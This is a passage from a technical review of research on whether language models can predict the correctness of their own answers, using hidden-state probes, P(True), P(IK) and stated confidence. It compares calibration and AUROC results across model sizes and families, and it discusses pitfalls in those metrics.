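This constant score contains no information about which answers are right, but it improves as the model's accuracy rises from 50% towards 100%. It is 0.157 at 80.5% accuracy and 0.121 at 85.9%. A rise of five or six percentage points in accuracy could therefore produce the whole reported improvement without a better probe. The gap between these models was larger on at least one test, a set of competition problems on which, without extended reasoning, the 1.7B model got 76.5% right and the 14B model got 88.5%.

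More generally, if answers with the same score form a group, then

Brier = a(1 − a) − S + C

Here S is the average squared distance between each group's success rate and a, and C is the average squared gap between each group's score and its success rate. Separating likely successes from likely failures raises S and improves the Brier score, while poor calibration raises C and worsens it. In the example with easy and hard questions, C is zero and the Brier score falls from 0.198 to 0.150 to 0.102, even though AUROC rises and then falls.

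The appendix of *What Am I Missing?* also gives different figures from the main text.

| Measure | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.197 | 0.209 | 0.195 |
| Calibration error | 0.103 | 0.157 | 0.154 |
| Rank correlation between probe score and correctness | 0.247 | 0.237 | 0.331 |
| Variation explained on validation examples | 80% | 80% | 55% |

In these figures, the Brier score hardly changes with model size, and calibration is worse in the two larger models than in the smallest. The last row divides the probe's squared error by a(1 − a) to adjust for the error rate, and the 14B model does worst on this measure. However, its probe had only 556 examples, compared with 988 and 1,533 for the smaller models. The largest model does best only on rank correlation. Luo and colleagues say that calibration improves linearly with model size, but their appendix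 does not support that.

Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, collected 144,000 attempts at hard mathematics problems from each of Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B. A probe that read the hidden states over a whole attempt predicted whether the final answer was right with an AUROC of 0.814 for the 4B model and 0.809 for the 8B. After they removed the effects of five properties, including the attempt's length and the problem's difficulty, the AUROCs fell to 0.729 and 0.722.

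The 8B model is only twice the size of the 4B model, but the study could probably have detected a gain like the one for statement truth. On Wu and Wei's Qwen2.5 curve for the all-layer probe, each doubling of model size multiplies probe error by 0.86. That would have reduced the error from 0.186 for the 4B model to 0.160 for the 8B model, but the measured 8B error was 0.191. The AUROCs varied by less than 0.01 between training runs. The two models also had similar accuracy, at 80% and 83%, so a change in the share of wrong answers is unlikely to have hidden a gain of that size.

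The kinds of errors did change with model size. Subhnil and colleagues restarted failed attempts from many intermediate points to see whether the model could still recover. In some attempts, one step put the right answer out of reach. In others, called near misses, the model could still have succeeded from every point tested. With a cutoff of 0.5, the probe misclassified 71% of the first group as correct for the 4B model and 81% for the 8B model. For near misses, the rates were 49% and 47%. Similar AUROCs can therefore hide different failures. The two models' wrong answers are also not the same, so no paired comparison is possible.

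Differences between model families can also matter more than size. *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (2025) tested probes on answers that models reach during their reasoning, and many of the best probes were linear. In mathematics, a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters generally had a clearer signal than a Llama model with 8 billion.

### Does the probe read the model or the question?

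If questions differ in difficulty, a probe can predict errors just by detecting which ones are hard. The probe in the easy-and-hard example reached 0.81 that way. How well this works depends on the subject. *HARISSA* (2026) reports that a classifier given only the question text predicted success with an AUROC of 0.74 on BBH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, but only 0.53 on medical exam questions. Success on the medical questions depends more on whether the model has learned a particular fact, which the wording doesn't reveal. The same study found that a probe was more accurate after the model answered than before, as expected when the answer adds information.

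Di Cicco (2026), in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, gave 444 programming tasks to a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and read the hidden state at the last token of the prompt. A linear probe on that state predicted whether the code would pass its tests with an AUROC of 0.881. Prompt length alone, a simple stand-in for difficulty, gave 0.657, and more flexible predictors based on length did no better.

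To remove the influence of prompt length, Di Cicco used linear regression to predict each of the hidden state's 2,560 entries from length, then subtracted the predictions. A probe on what remained still reached 0.842, so length explains little of the signal. But the tasks varied in difficulty, and a short problem can be hard, so removing the effect of length doesn't control for difficulty. The probe may be detecting the kinds of programming task that this model, or any model, tends to fail.

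*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) controlled directly for difficulty, using synthetic logic questions and a 2.6-billion-parameter model that runs its 48 layers four times on each token. In an earlier version of the test, the probe read everything up to the line marked "final answer". But in one large set of questions, 56% of the usable answers had already stated the correct conclusion by then, so the probe could have been checking an answer instead of predicting one. Kirin therefore limited the probe to the first 48 tokens of reasoning and excluded answers that had already stated a conclusion.

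On the first set of questions, a probe on the hidden states predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for a baseline using the probabilities the model had assigned to its own tokens. Kirin then generated 1,164 new questions and added six facts about each question to the baseline, including its length and number of proof steps. This baseline scored 0.681 and the hidden states 0.683. Together they reached 0.734, a gain of 0.053 over the baseline (95% interval −0.006 to 0.109). Much of what the probe had predicted could therefore be predicted from the question.

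Comparing two answers to the same question controls for difficulty. Among 73 pairs of one right and one wrong answer, the probe scored the right one higher 74% of the time, so it was detecting more than difficulty. It seems to have detected mostly how quickly the model reached an answer. Over a larger set of 237 pairs, it chose correctly 76% of the time when the wrong answer came sooner, and 52% of the time otherwise. A simple classifier that read the same 48 tokens as text did about as well. On GSM8K and on a sister model, the probe chose correctly in 53% and 57% of pairs, neither clearly different from chance.

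Even a signal that is not about difficulty may not be specific to the model. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) trained language models to predict whether answers were correct, and found that they were no better at predicting their own correctness than at predicting another model's. The stronger model predicted better, apparently because it could answer more of the questions correctly. Larger models could likewise predict correctness better because they have more knowledge of the subject, rather than more knowledge of themselves.

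### How firm the size trend is

For factual recall, the trend with size is plausible but tentative. The 70B model's results on Medals, its broader transfer and the smaller number of examples it needed all support the trend, but they come from one study with a single model of that size. *One Axis, No Brake* (2026) tested a longer series of sizes and did not find steady improvement. It measured how well models could tell their right answers from their wrong ones, using 200 questions per test. AUROC was near chance at 1.5 billion parameters and 0.78 at 7 billion, then stayed between about 0.73 and 0.83 up to 72 billion. With 40 errors among 200 answers, an AUROC near 0.8 is uncertain by at least 0.07 either way, so the test could have missed a modest rise or fall beyond 7 billion. The safest reading is that very small models have a weaker signal and that gains beyond about 7 billion parameters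 are uncertain.

A stronger test would use models of several sizes from one family, all with the same post-training, and sample many answers to each question. Researchers could then keep only the questions that every model sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong, and compare right and wrong answers within each question. That would hold difficulty fixed and give every model the same mix of questions. Fewer questions qualify when the models differ greatly in size, because a large model may always correctly answer a question that a small one always gets wrong.

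Studies of reasoning have not established a size trend. The precise comparison of models with 4 and 8 billion parameters found no gain, and the apparent gain up to 14 billion depends on a Brier score that the same paper's appendix contradicts. Neither result rules out an improvement over a wider range, such as the 147-fold range that Wu and Wei covered for statement truth. For code, Di Cicco tested only one model, so the high AUROC shows that the signal can exist at 4 billion parameters but not how size affects it.

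## Self-evaluation from 800 million to 52 billion parameters, and since

Another way to estimate whether a model's answer is right is to ask the model. Kadavath and colleagues did this in 2022 with four Anthropic base models with 800 million, 3 billion, 12 billion and 52 billion parameters. The models shared an architecture and training set-up, and each had trained on 850 billion tokens, so they differed in little besides size. They are now far less capable than the best models, but comparing them still shows the effect of size more clearly than the 2026 retests do.

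### Asking a model about its own answer

The models answered trivia questions from TriviaQA, arithmetic problems, GSM8K word problems and Python programming tasks from HumanEval. They also predicted the missing last word of passages from LAMBADA. The researchers sampled each answer at temperature 1, meaning the model picked tokens in proportion to their probabilities. They then gave the same model the P(True) prompt, which contains the question, the model's own answer and the options True and False.

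The researchers tried this prompt with no examples from the test (zero-shot) and with 20 worked examples from it at the start (20-shot). The zero-shot version could still begin with six hand-written examples. Either version could also list five answers the model had sampled for the question, including the one to be judged. If those five name four different people as the third US president, the prompt includes evidence that the model's answers disagree.

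Without examples from the test, the 52-billion-parameter model ranked right answers above wrong ones fairly well, but its probabilities were badly calibrated. For instance, it gave almost every arithmetic answer a P(True) above 0.5. Adding the 20 examples mainly improved calibration and had little effect on AUROC, probably because the model can learn from the examples how often answers are right on this test and move all its probabilities up or down without changing their order. Listing the sampled answers helped more with short answers than with code and word problems, where the model had to compare several long solutions.

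Judging its own answers is hard for a model because its wrong answers are ones it gave enough probability to generate. When Kadavath and colleagues instead used ready-made right and wrong answers from a large collection of multiple-choice questions, the largest model was well calibrated except at probabilities near 0 and 1, where it was overconfident.

### Which measures improved with size

AUROC and calibration for P(True) improved with model size on almost every task. Kadavath and colleagues published these trends as charts without the underlying numbers, so it is uncertain how large the gains were.

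The Brier score was the main exception. On code, arithmetic and word problems it did not fall steadily as models grew, because the smallest models almost always failed. By the earlier formula a(1 − a), a model that cannot distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones can score about 0.02 if it is right 2% of the time, but would score 0.25 if it were right half the time. A larger model can therefore be much better at self-evaluation and still have a worse (higher) score. Calibration error makes small models look better in the same way.

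Another exception was entropy, which measures how much a model's answers vary and does not require the model to evaluate them. Kadavath and colleagues calculated it from 200 sampled answers to each question. High entropy usually suggests that the model is guessing, but on HumanEval, entropy became a worse predictor of success as models grew, because larger models wrote many different programs that all worked. So as models grow, one measure of uncertainty can become a better predictor while another becomes worse, even on the same task.

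### Better judges, harder answers

Model size affects both how well a model judges answers and how hard its own answers are to judge. To separate these effects, Kadavath and colleagues had models of each size judge answers from models of every other size. Larger models were better at judging the same answers, but for any given judge, smaller models' answers were always easier to classify as right or wrong. When the four models evaluated their own answers, the larger models' better judging outweighed the difficulty of their answers, and AUROC rose with size.

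Later studies found the same two effects. *Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) used base models from the Llama-2 and Qwen-2 families, kept only the answers a judge approved, and measured how much accuracy rose. The gain was larger with a stronger judge and smaller when a stronger model wrote the answers.

*Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 post-trained models, each as both writer and judge. The judge wrote out its reasoning before giving a verdict. On mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from Qwen3-32B. Weak models often contradicted themselves or made other obvious errors, while strong models tended to make one early mistake and then reason consistently from it.

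A judge's own ability to solve problems also mattered, but how much depended on the difficulty of the problems. On problems of medium difficulty, judging accuracy rose almost linearly with solving ability. On hard mathematics problems, it levelled off at about 65%, where 50% is chance. Zhou and colleagues noticed that judges tend to solve the problem themselves and compare results. When judges rejected correct answers to hard problems, 39% of the rejections involved a mistake in the judge's own solution. Checking an answer therefore draws on the same skill as producing one, and a model is likely to miss an error that it would make again.

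### Does verification improve faster than generation?

Kadavath and colleagues made the stronger claim that models improve faster at checking answers than at producing them. They compared a model's overall accuracy with its accuracy on answers with a P(True) above 0.5. Accuracy was substantially higher on those answers, and the gap grew with model size.

But this gap can grow even if the judging does not improve. Suppose the model gives a P(True) above 0.5 to a share t of its right answers and a share f of its wrong ones. If its overall accuracy is a, then its accuracy on the accepted answers is

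a·t / (a·t + (1 − a)·f)

The table gives the result for a judge that always accepts 80% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones.

| Overall accuracy | Accuracy on accepted answers | Gap | Gap as a share of the room for improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 12% | 7 points | 8% |
| 20% | 40% | 20 points | 25% |
| 40% | 64% | 24 points | 40% |
| 80% | 91% | 11 points | 57% |

The gap more than triples between 5% and 40% accuracy, even though the judge is equally good in every row. It then shrinks because few errors are left to remove. The smallest models in the 2022 study failed nearly every problem in arithmetic, code and GSM8K, so any judge better than chance would have produced a growing gap on these tasks as model size increased. The ratio t/f is a fairer measure because it does not depend on accuracy. Judging improves if this ratio rises with size, or if it stays the same while the errors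 get harder to spot.

The same arithmetic helps to explain a later result. Song and colleagues had base models filter their own answers to mathematics problems, and measured the gain both in points and as a share of the room for improvement. With some checking methods, the relative gain rose steadily with pretraining compute, but the gain in points did not. Filtering by a score much like P(True) added 3.4, 5.3, 4.7 and 2.4 points for four Qwen-2 models, from smallest to largest. In the table, too, the gap in points rises and falls while the relative gap keeps growing, even though the judge stays the same.

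On factual questions, Song and colleagues' Qwen-2 models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters answered 14%, 29% and 41% correctly, and filtering never raised accuracy by as much as one point. This seems to conflict with the 2022 results, where P(True) did separate right from wrong answers to trivia questions, but the two studies filtered differently. In the 2022 comparison, a low P(True) could remove a whole question from the accepted group. Song and colleagues sampled 128 answers to each question and filtered within that set, so every question kept the same weight. The results suggest that on trivia, P(True) mostly detects which questions the model can answer and helps little in choosing among its answers to one question. That is still useful for many applications, because a system can decline to answer the questions it is likely to get wrong.

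Models can recognise some facts that they cannot yet recall. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, trained eight models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on invented facts, such as the name of a cure for an imaginary disease. Every model learned to accept the right answer and reject a wrong one before it could produce the right answer. With more training, this gap closed in most models, and it closed sooner in the larger ones. The commercial models GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 showed a similar pattern on real facts. When a fact had moderate coverage online, they could often check it even if they could not recall it, but for well-covered facts the gap had mostly closed. The advantage of checking a fact over recalling it therefore seems to appear and later disappear as a model learns that fact better.

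In mathematics, the advantage persists even in strong models. *Hard2Verify* (2025) had three models check the individual steps of their own solutions to very difficult problems. The models consistently judged a larger share of steps accurately than they had got right when solving the problems. But a judge that accepted every step would be accurate on exactly the share of steps that were right, so this comparison shows only that the models did better than accepting everything.

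This evidence supports the narrower claim from 2022 that, within one family, larger models are better at judging their own answers. The claim that this ability improves faster than generation is harder to support, because it requires a common scale for the two abilities, and neither the gap in points nor the relative gap provides one.

### Predicting success before answering

P(True) needs an answer to judge, while P(IK) needs only the question. In the earlier example, where 20 of a question's 30 sampled answers were right, the average training loss is

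−(20 log p + 10 log(1 − p)) / 30

which is lowest when the predicted probability p is 2/3. The yes-or-no labels therefore work as a soft label equal to the model's success rate.

When Kadavath and colleagues trained P(IK) only on trivia and tested it on arithmetic, LAMBADA and Python functions, AUROC generally rose with model size, so P(IK) transferred better in larger models. But training P(IK) changes the whole model, unlike training a linear probe, so the trend is weak evidence that larger models' original hidden states were easier to read. Larger models may learn more from the same fine-tuning data.

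Kadavath and colleagues published exact results for the largest model. They counted a question as known if the model answered it correctly in more than half of 30 samples. The second kind of training in the table used every task except GSM8K.

| Test (52-billion-parameter model) | AUROC, trained on trivia only | AUROC, trained on four tasks | Brier score, trained on trivia only | Brier score, trained on four tasks |
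|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.864 | 0.873 | 0.151 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 | 0.194 | 0.042 |
| LAMBADA | 0.606 | 0.853 | 0.431 | 0.108 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 | 0.164 | 0.109 |
| GSM8K | 0.624 | 0.752 | 0.200 | 0.121 |

Ranking often transferred better than calibration. On arithmetic, the trivia-trained model had an AUROC of 0.928, but its Brier score was more than four times as high as after training on arithmetic. On LAMBADA, its predictions were uniformly too low, and its Brier score of 0.431 was much worse than the 0.25 from always predicting 0.5. Neither training set included GSM8K, so the rise in AUROC from 0.624 to 0.752 shows that training on more varied tasks helped with an unfamiliar one.

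The researchers also tested whether P(IK) reflects a particular model's knowledge or just a question's difficulty. They trained two 12-billion-parameter models, A and B, on different pretraining data, then looked at trivia questions that only one of them got right. Model A's average P(IK) was 0.463 on the questions only A got right and 0.408 on those only B got right. Model B's averages were 0.477 on the questions only B got right and 0.409 on those only A got right. P(IK) therefore contains some information about the individual model, but the differences of five to seven percentage points are small, and it could mostly reflect general difficulty.

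P(IK) also changes with information in the prompt. The largest model gave a P(IK) of 18% to a question about which state set up a rodeo hall of fame in 2013. When a Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame preceded the question, P(IK) rose to 78%, although training had included only questions without added context. On GSM8K, good hints raised P(IK) more than misleading ones, but misleading hints still partly fooled the model.

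Kadavath and colleagues first tried having the model write its confidence as a percentage, in steps of ten, hoping that a few examples in the prompt would help it adapt to new tasks. Early experiments showed no major gains, and they used the output head instead.

### Calibration after post-training

The 2022 results come almost entirely from base models. In one short experiment, Kadavath and colleagues tested versions trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards a model for responses that people prefer. These versions were badly calibrated on multiple-choice questions because this training concentrates probability on the responses that earn the most reward.

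A simple adjustment fixed most of the damage. Dividing every logit by a temperature T before turning the logits into probabilities makes the probabilities less extreme when T is above 1. For a choice between True and False with a margin m, this gives

P(True) = 1 / (1 + exp(−m/T))

A margin of 5 normally gives a probability of 0.993, but with T = 2.5 it gives 0.88. This one temperature largely restored calibration on three different tests. For a True/False judgment, temperature cannot change the order of the answers, so AUROC stays the same. It also cannot move a probability across 0.5. It can therefore correct a model whose margins are all too large, but not one that leans towards "True" on everything.

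Both kinds of damage can occur in recent models. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared base and post-trained versions of six models on MMLU, a large set of four-option exam questions. For every question, each model gave a P(True) for each option, as if that option were the proposed answer.

| Model | Calibration error, base | Calibration error, post-trained | Brier score, base | Brier score, post-trained |
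|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.191 | 0.233 | 0.193 | 0.224 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.027 | 0.113 | 0.099 | 0.183 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.164 | 0.214 | 0.173 | 0.215 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.133 | 0.194 | 0.142 | 0.190 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.021 | 0.655 | 0.188 | 0.652 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.043 | 0.318 | 0.180 | 0.317 |

Post-training made calibration worse in all six models. In each family, the larger post-trained model was better calibrated than the smaller one, which agrees with the 2022 trend. Among the base models, the larger one was better calibrated only in the Llama and Qwen families.

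The base version of Gemma-3-4B has the lowest calibration error in the table, but its probabilities were hardly more useful than a constant 0.25. Exactly one option in four is correct, so always answering 0.25 would give a calibration error of zero and a Brier score of 0.1875. The base model's Brier score was 0.188. After post-training it was 0.652, not far from the 0.75 the model would get by being certain that every option was true. If the post-trained model's margins were nearly all positive, temperature scaling could not bring the score much below 0.25.

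One cause of the overconfidence is specific to chat models. When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues presented an answer as the model's own earlier message, P(True) was on average 0.16 higher than when a user had supplied the same answer. For GPT-5.2, the difference was 0.08. The 2022 base models could not tell their own text from anyone else's, so this bias could not have affected them. If the bias raised every margin by the same amount, it would harm calibration but leave AUROC unchanged.

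Adjusting the temperature is still a common way to improve calibration. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) compared this with several kinds of retraining on four poorly calibrated models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

### Two retests with recent models

*Also Smaller Models Can Reasonably Self-Evaluate Their Confidence* (Kapikiran, Decker and Runkler, 2026) tested five post-trained models from five families on MMLU, TruthfulQA's questions about common misconceptions, and MedMCQA's medical entrance exam questions. The table gives accuracy and the AUROC of plain P(True), in which the model judges a single answer without examples. OpenAI has not disclosed the size of GPT-4.1.

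| Model | TruthfulQA: accuracy, AUROC | MMLU: accuracy, AUROC | MedMCQA: accuracy, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 65%, 0.71 | 56%, 0.62 | 42%, 0.64 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 60%, 0.51 | 60%, 0.51 | 40%, 0.50 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 61%, 0.73 | 48%, 0.66 | 31%, 0.67 |
| Gemma-4-E4B (about 4B) | 48%, 0.71 | 38%, 0.67 | 19%, 0.67 |
| Ministral-3-3B | 36%, 0.57 | 35%, 0.67 | 20%, 0.65 |

Accuracy tends to fall as models get smaller, but AUROC does not. On MMLU, the 3-billion-parameter model ranked its answers better than GPT-4.1 did. Kapikiran and colleagues concluded that self-evaluation quality is largely stable across model sizes.

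That conclusion rests on the best of nine scoring methods for each model and test, where AUROC ranged from 0.62 to 0.74. Choosing the best method after seeing the results inflates the scores. It also hides that plain P(True) performed at chance for GPT-OSS-120B on all three tests. The best method for that model was always the probability of the answer's own wording, which involves no self-evaluation. Even the best scores varied across models. On MMLU they rose steadily from 0.62 for GPT-4.1 to 0.72 for the smallest model, while on TruthfulQA the smallest model did worst.

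In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues found that even their largest model chose "none of the above" too rarely, which lowered its accuracy and calibration. In one of the nine methods, Kapikiran and colleagues added this option to a list of the model's own answers and treated a high probability for it as a warning sign. For GPT-4.1 and Ministral-3-3B, this raised AUROC in 11 of 12 comparisons. The option can help rank a model's answers even if the model underuses it, because ranking depends only on where the option's probability is relatively high.

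The other retest, *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (Phalod, 2026), used multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA and from ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult science questions. The model's answer was the option whose words had the highest average log-probability, and the same model then judged whether that answer was true or false.

| Model | Accuracy on ARC | AUROC of P(True) on ARC | AUROC of P(True) on TruthfulQA |
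|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 28% | 0.525 | 0.363 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 49% | 0.765 | 0.548 |
| Phi-2 (2.7B) | 53% | 0.759 | 0.608 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60% | 0.886 | 0.667 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 28% | 0.463 | 0.494 |

The largest model did worst on ARC, so AUROC doesn't consistently rise with parameter count. The two Qwen models do fit the 2022 pattern. Their AUROC on ARC rose from 0.765 at 1.5 billion parameters to 0.886 at 7 billion. The gain on TruthfulQA depended on the prompt. A slightly different introduction shrank it from 0.12 to less than 0.05, with the smaller model scoring 0.620 and the larger one 0.665.

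The method of choosing answers may have made self-evaluation look better than it is. Average log-probability is a crude way to pick an option, and a model might choose differently if asked directly. Some of the errors that Qwen2.5-7B detected could have come from the scoring rule and not from the model's own judgment. The cross-judging experiments showed that errors from a weak source are easier to spot. On TruthfulQA, the total log-probability of the chosen option predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.742, better than P(True) did for the same model, and needed no second prompt.

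Several differences between the studies could explain why these results don't match those from 2022. The most important is probably that Kadavath and colleagues compared models that differed in little besides size, whereas every model in the other 2026 test came from a different family. Differences in training data and post-training can easily outweigh a difference in size, as they did for truth probes. In the only pair of related models in either retest, the larger model did better.

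AUROC could also stay flat while larger models get better at judging answers, if their own errors are harder to detect. GPT-4.1 had to find the errors among its fairly accurate answers, while Ministral-3-3B could score well by recognising its many failures, some of them probably obvious. In 2022, the improvement in judging outweighed the added difficulty of detecting errors. Among the recent models, the two effects may roughly cancel out. Kapikiran and colleagues did not have models judge each other's answers, so their results cannot separate the two.

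The prompts differed as well. In 2022 the models did best with 20 examples and a plain question about truth. The prompt for the five recent models had no examples and had them judge whether an answer was "factual, informative, unbiased, and safe". A model could reasonably reject a correct answer as uninformative, which would lower AUROC even if the model could recognize the answer as correct.

Reasoning models may need a different test. GPT-OSS-120B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B, both trained to write out their reasoning before they answer, scored close to chance on P(True). The researchers measured the probability of the verdict immediately after the prompt, before either model could reason about the answer, so the scores may understate how well these models can judge an answer after reasoning.

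## Confidence stated in words at different model sizes

P(True) requires token probabilities, but anyone can ask a model to state its confidence. In *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026), Shen asked eleven post-trained models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters to answer multiple-choice questions with a letter and a confidence from 0 to 100. Every model's median confidence was between 80 and 100 on both tests, although accuracy ranged from 22% to 92%. Larger models were better calibrated, but mainly because their accuracy was higher and therefore closer to their stated confidence, which hardly changed with size.

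### A fixed number and a rising accuracy

Consider a model that writes "90%" after every answer. All its answers fall into one bin, so if its accuracy is a, its calibration error is

ECE = |0.9 − a|

If a model always states 90% confidence, its calibration error is 0.4 at 50% accuracy, 0.1 at 80% and zero at 90%. AUROC is 0.5 each time, because right and wrong answers all get the same confidence. Calibration goes from poor to perfect, but a user still can't use the stated confidence to tell which answers to trust.

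Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, contrasts a model that always states the same confidence with one that writes 95% after every right answer and 60% after every wrong one. If the second model is right 80% of the time, its ECE is 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.60 = 0.16. Its AUROC is 1, but its ECE is worse than that of a model that always writes 90% and is right 90% of the time, which has an ECE of zero.

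Shen's results look much more like the constant model. The questions came from ARC-Challenge and TruthfulQA.

| Model | ARC: accuracy | ARC: ECE | ARC: AUROC | TruthfulQA: accuracy | TruthfulQA: ECE | TruthfulQA: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 33.7% | 0.497 | 0.522 | 22.4% | 0.631 | 0.477 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 66.5% | 0.210 | 0.492 | 42.9% | 0.412 | 0.495 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 75.0% | 0.229 | 0.554 | 59.0% | 0.389 | 0.537 |
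| Qwen2.5-7B | 87.9% | 0.043 | 0.579 | 69.2% | 0.211 | 0.581 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 91.8% | 0.023 | 0.655 | 78.5% | 0.129 | 0.629 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 26.4% | 0.546 | 0.531 | 24.8% | 0.539 | 0.503 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 63.5% | 0.240 | 0.533 | 41.6% | 0.425 | 0.468 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 75.8% | 0.164 | 0.538 | 50.7% | 0.401 | 0.519 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 25.5% | 0.687 | 0.516 | 23.7% | 0.675 | 0.489 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.6% | 0.224 | 0.544 | 41.2% | 0.541 | 0.527 |
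| Gemma-3-12B | 89.2% | 0.068 | 0.509 | 67.1% | 0.262 | 0.640 |

If an overconfident model always stated the same confidence, its accuracy and ECE would add up to that confidence. For Qwen2.5 on ARC, the sum is between 0.83 and 0.98 at all five sizes, even though accuracy nearly triples.

Ranking improves much less. In Qwen2.5, AUROC rises at every step from 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on both tests, but in Llama it barely changes. Gemma-3-12B has the highest AUROC on TruthfulQA, above the larger Qwen2.5-14B, but is close to chance on ARC, where it answers 89% of the questions correctly.

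Even the gains on TruthfulQA may depend on the prompt. Shen repeated that test with a reworded prompt on Gemma-3-1B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B, and all three had an AUROC between 0.54 and 0.58. Qwen2.5-14B's lead over Gemma-3-1B shrank from 0.14 to at most 0.04.

Recalibration fixes the numbers but not the ranking. Temperature scaling, which cannot move a probability across 0.5, can only partly correct a model that is always more than 50% confident and usually wrong. Platt scaling adds an offset b to the rescaled logit:

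p′ = 1 / (1 + exp(−(k · logit(p) + b)))

For Gemma-3-1B on ARC, the best temperature reduced ECE from 0.687 to 0.262, and Platt scaling reduced it to 0.030. AUROC stayed at 0.516 because the formula preserves the order of the answers when k is above zero.

Shen then looked for a confidence threshold above which each model could answer alone, with 95% assurance that under 20% of those answers would be wrong. Only three of the 22 combinations of model and test had one. On ARC, the thresholds for Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B kept over 93% of their answers, so these models met the limit mostly because they were accurate. The third threshold, for Qwen2.5-14B on TruthfulQA, was the only one that excluded many answers. It kept 44% of them, and 14% of those were wrong, compared with 21.5% of all the model's answers on that test.

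### Near-maximum confidence from 3 to 9 billion parameters

Cacioli (2026), in *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, tested whether stated confidence varies enough to be useful, and preregistered the hypotheses and tests. Seven post-trained models from several families answered 524 trivia questions and stated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. On average, 91.7% of the answers came with a confidence of at least 95%. Two models, Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B, never stated a confidence below 50%.

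All seven models failed a screen that rejects a confidence signal if, for example, at least 95% of a model's wrong answers have a confidence of 50% or more. AUROC was still slightly above chance, from 0.527 to 0.683, because the few lower confidence values provided some information. Averaged over the seven models, confidence correlated at 0.50 with question difficulty.

Ties at the top of the scale limit how well confidence can rank answers, and the limit depends on accuracy. Suppose a share c of all answers gets the same top value, and accuracy a is no higher than c. In the best case, every right answer is at the top and every lower value belongs to a wrong answer. The share of wrong answers still at the top is then (c − a)/(1 − a). They tie with the right answers, so

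maximum AUROC = 1 − (c − a) / (2(1 − a))

When 91.7% of answers get the top confidence level, the maximum is 0.60 for a model that is right 60% of the time and 0.92 for one that is right 90% of the time. A more accurate model can write "95%" just as often and still rank its answers well, if the few answers it doubts are wrong. Near-constant confidence limits small models much more, because they get more answers wrong than they express doubt about.

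Cacioli also tried to fix the problem in one small model. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), the post-trained Gemma-3-4B started with an AUROC of 0.554 on trivia, and its stated confidence was at the ceiling for 97.7% of answers. Cacioli sampled ten answers to each of 2,000 training questions and set a target confidence based on how many were right, ranging from 5% for none to 95% for all ten. Cacioli then trained the model on its most common answer to each question, followed by the target confidence.

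The preregistered version kept only the 1,107 questions on which the most common answer was right, to avoid teaching the model false answers. This removed nearly all the low confidence targets, so the model learned to write 95% regardless of the question. AUROC fell to 0.509, and accuracy fell from 57% to 50%.

Cacioli then restored the other 893 questions, which was not in the original plan. AUROC on new trivia questions rose to 0.774. Training on the same targets in shuffled order gave 0.501, so the gain depended on matching each target to its question. But the model now wrote either 5% or 95% almost every time. Of the answers marked 95%, 77% were right, and of those marked 5%, 22% were right. The trained model could sort its answers into two groups but not express degrees of confidence, probably because it had answered most training questions correctly either all ten times or never. Accuracy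 again fell to about 50%. On MMLU, which was not used in training, AUROC rose only from 0.535 to 0.616.

The experiment shows that a 4-billion-parameter model can produce a more informative confidence number than it normally does. This result needs confirmation because the successful version of the experiment was exploratory and covered only one model.

### Larger and commercial models

Most studies find that larger models monitor their own answers better, according to the survey *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026). But the evidence comes from a few models, which either have fewer than 9 billion parameters or are commercial models of undisclosed size.

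Cacioli's atlas covers 33 models, including some of the sizes in between, tested on MMLU questions in March and April 2026. The AUROC of stated confidence ranged from 0.498 for Gemma-3-1B to 0.806 for Claude Opus 4.6. The table compares models of the same generation within a family. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have not published parameter counts for GPT-5.4, Claude or Gemini, so those rows compare models by capability, which is only an indirect measure of size.

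| Models, from smallest or least capable to largest or most capable | AUROC of stated confidence |
|---|---|
| Gemma 3: 1B, 4B, 12B, 27B | 0.498, 0.528, 0.505, 0.565 |
| GPT-oss: 20B, 120B | 0.793, 0.800 |
| Qwen: 80B, 235B | 0.637, 0.621 |
| GPT-5.4: nano, mini, full | 0.582, 0.651, 0.649 |
| Claude 4.5: Haiku, Sonnet, Opus | 0.767, 0.795, 0.798 |
| Gemini 2.0: Flash-Lite, Flash | 0.639, 0.623 |
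| Gemini 2.5: Flash, Pro | 0.728, 0.712 |

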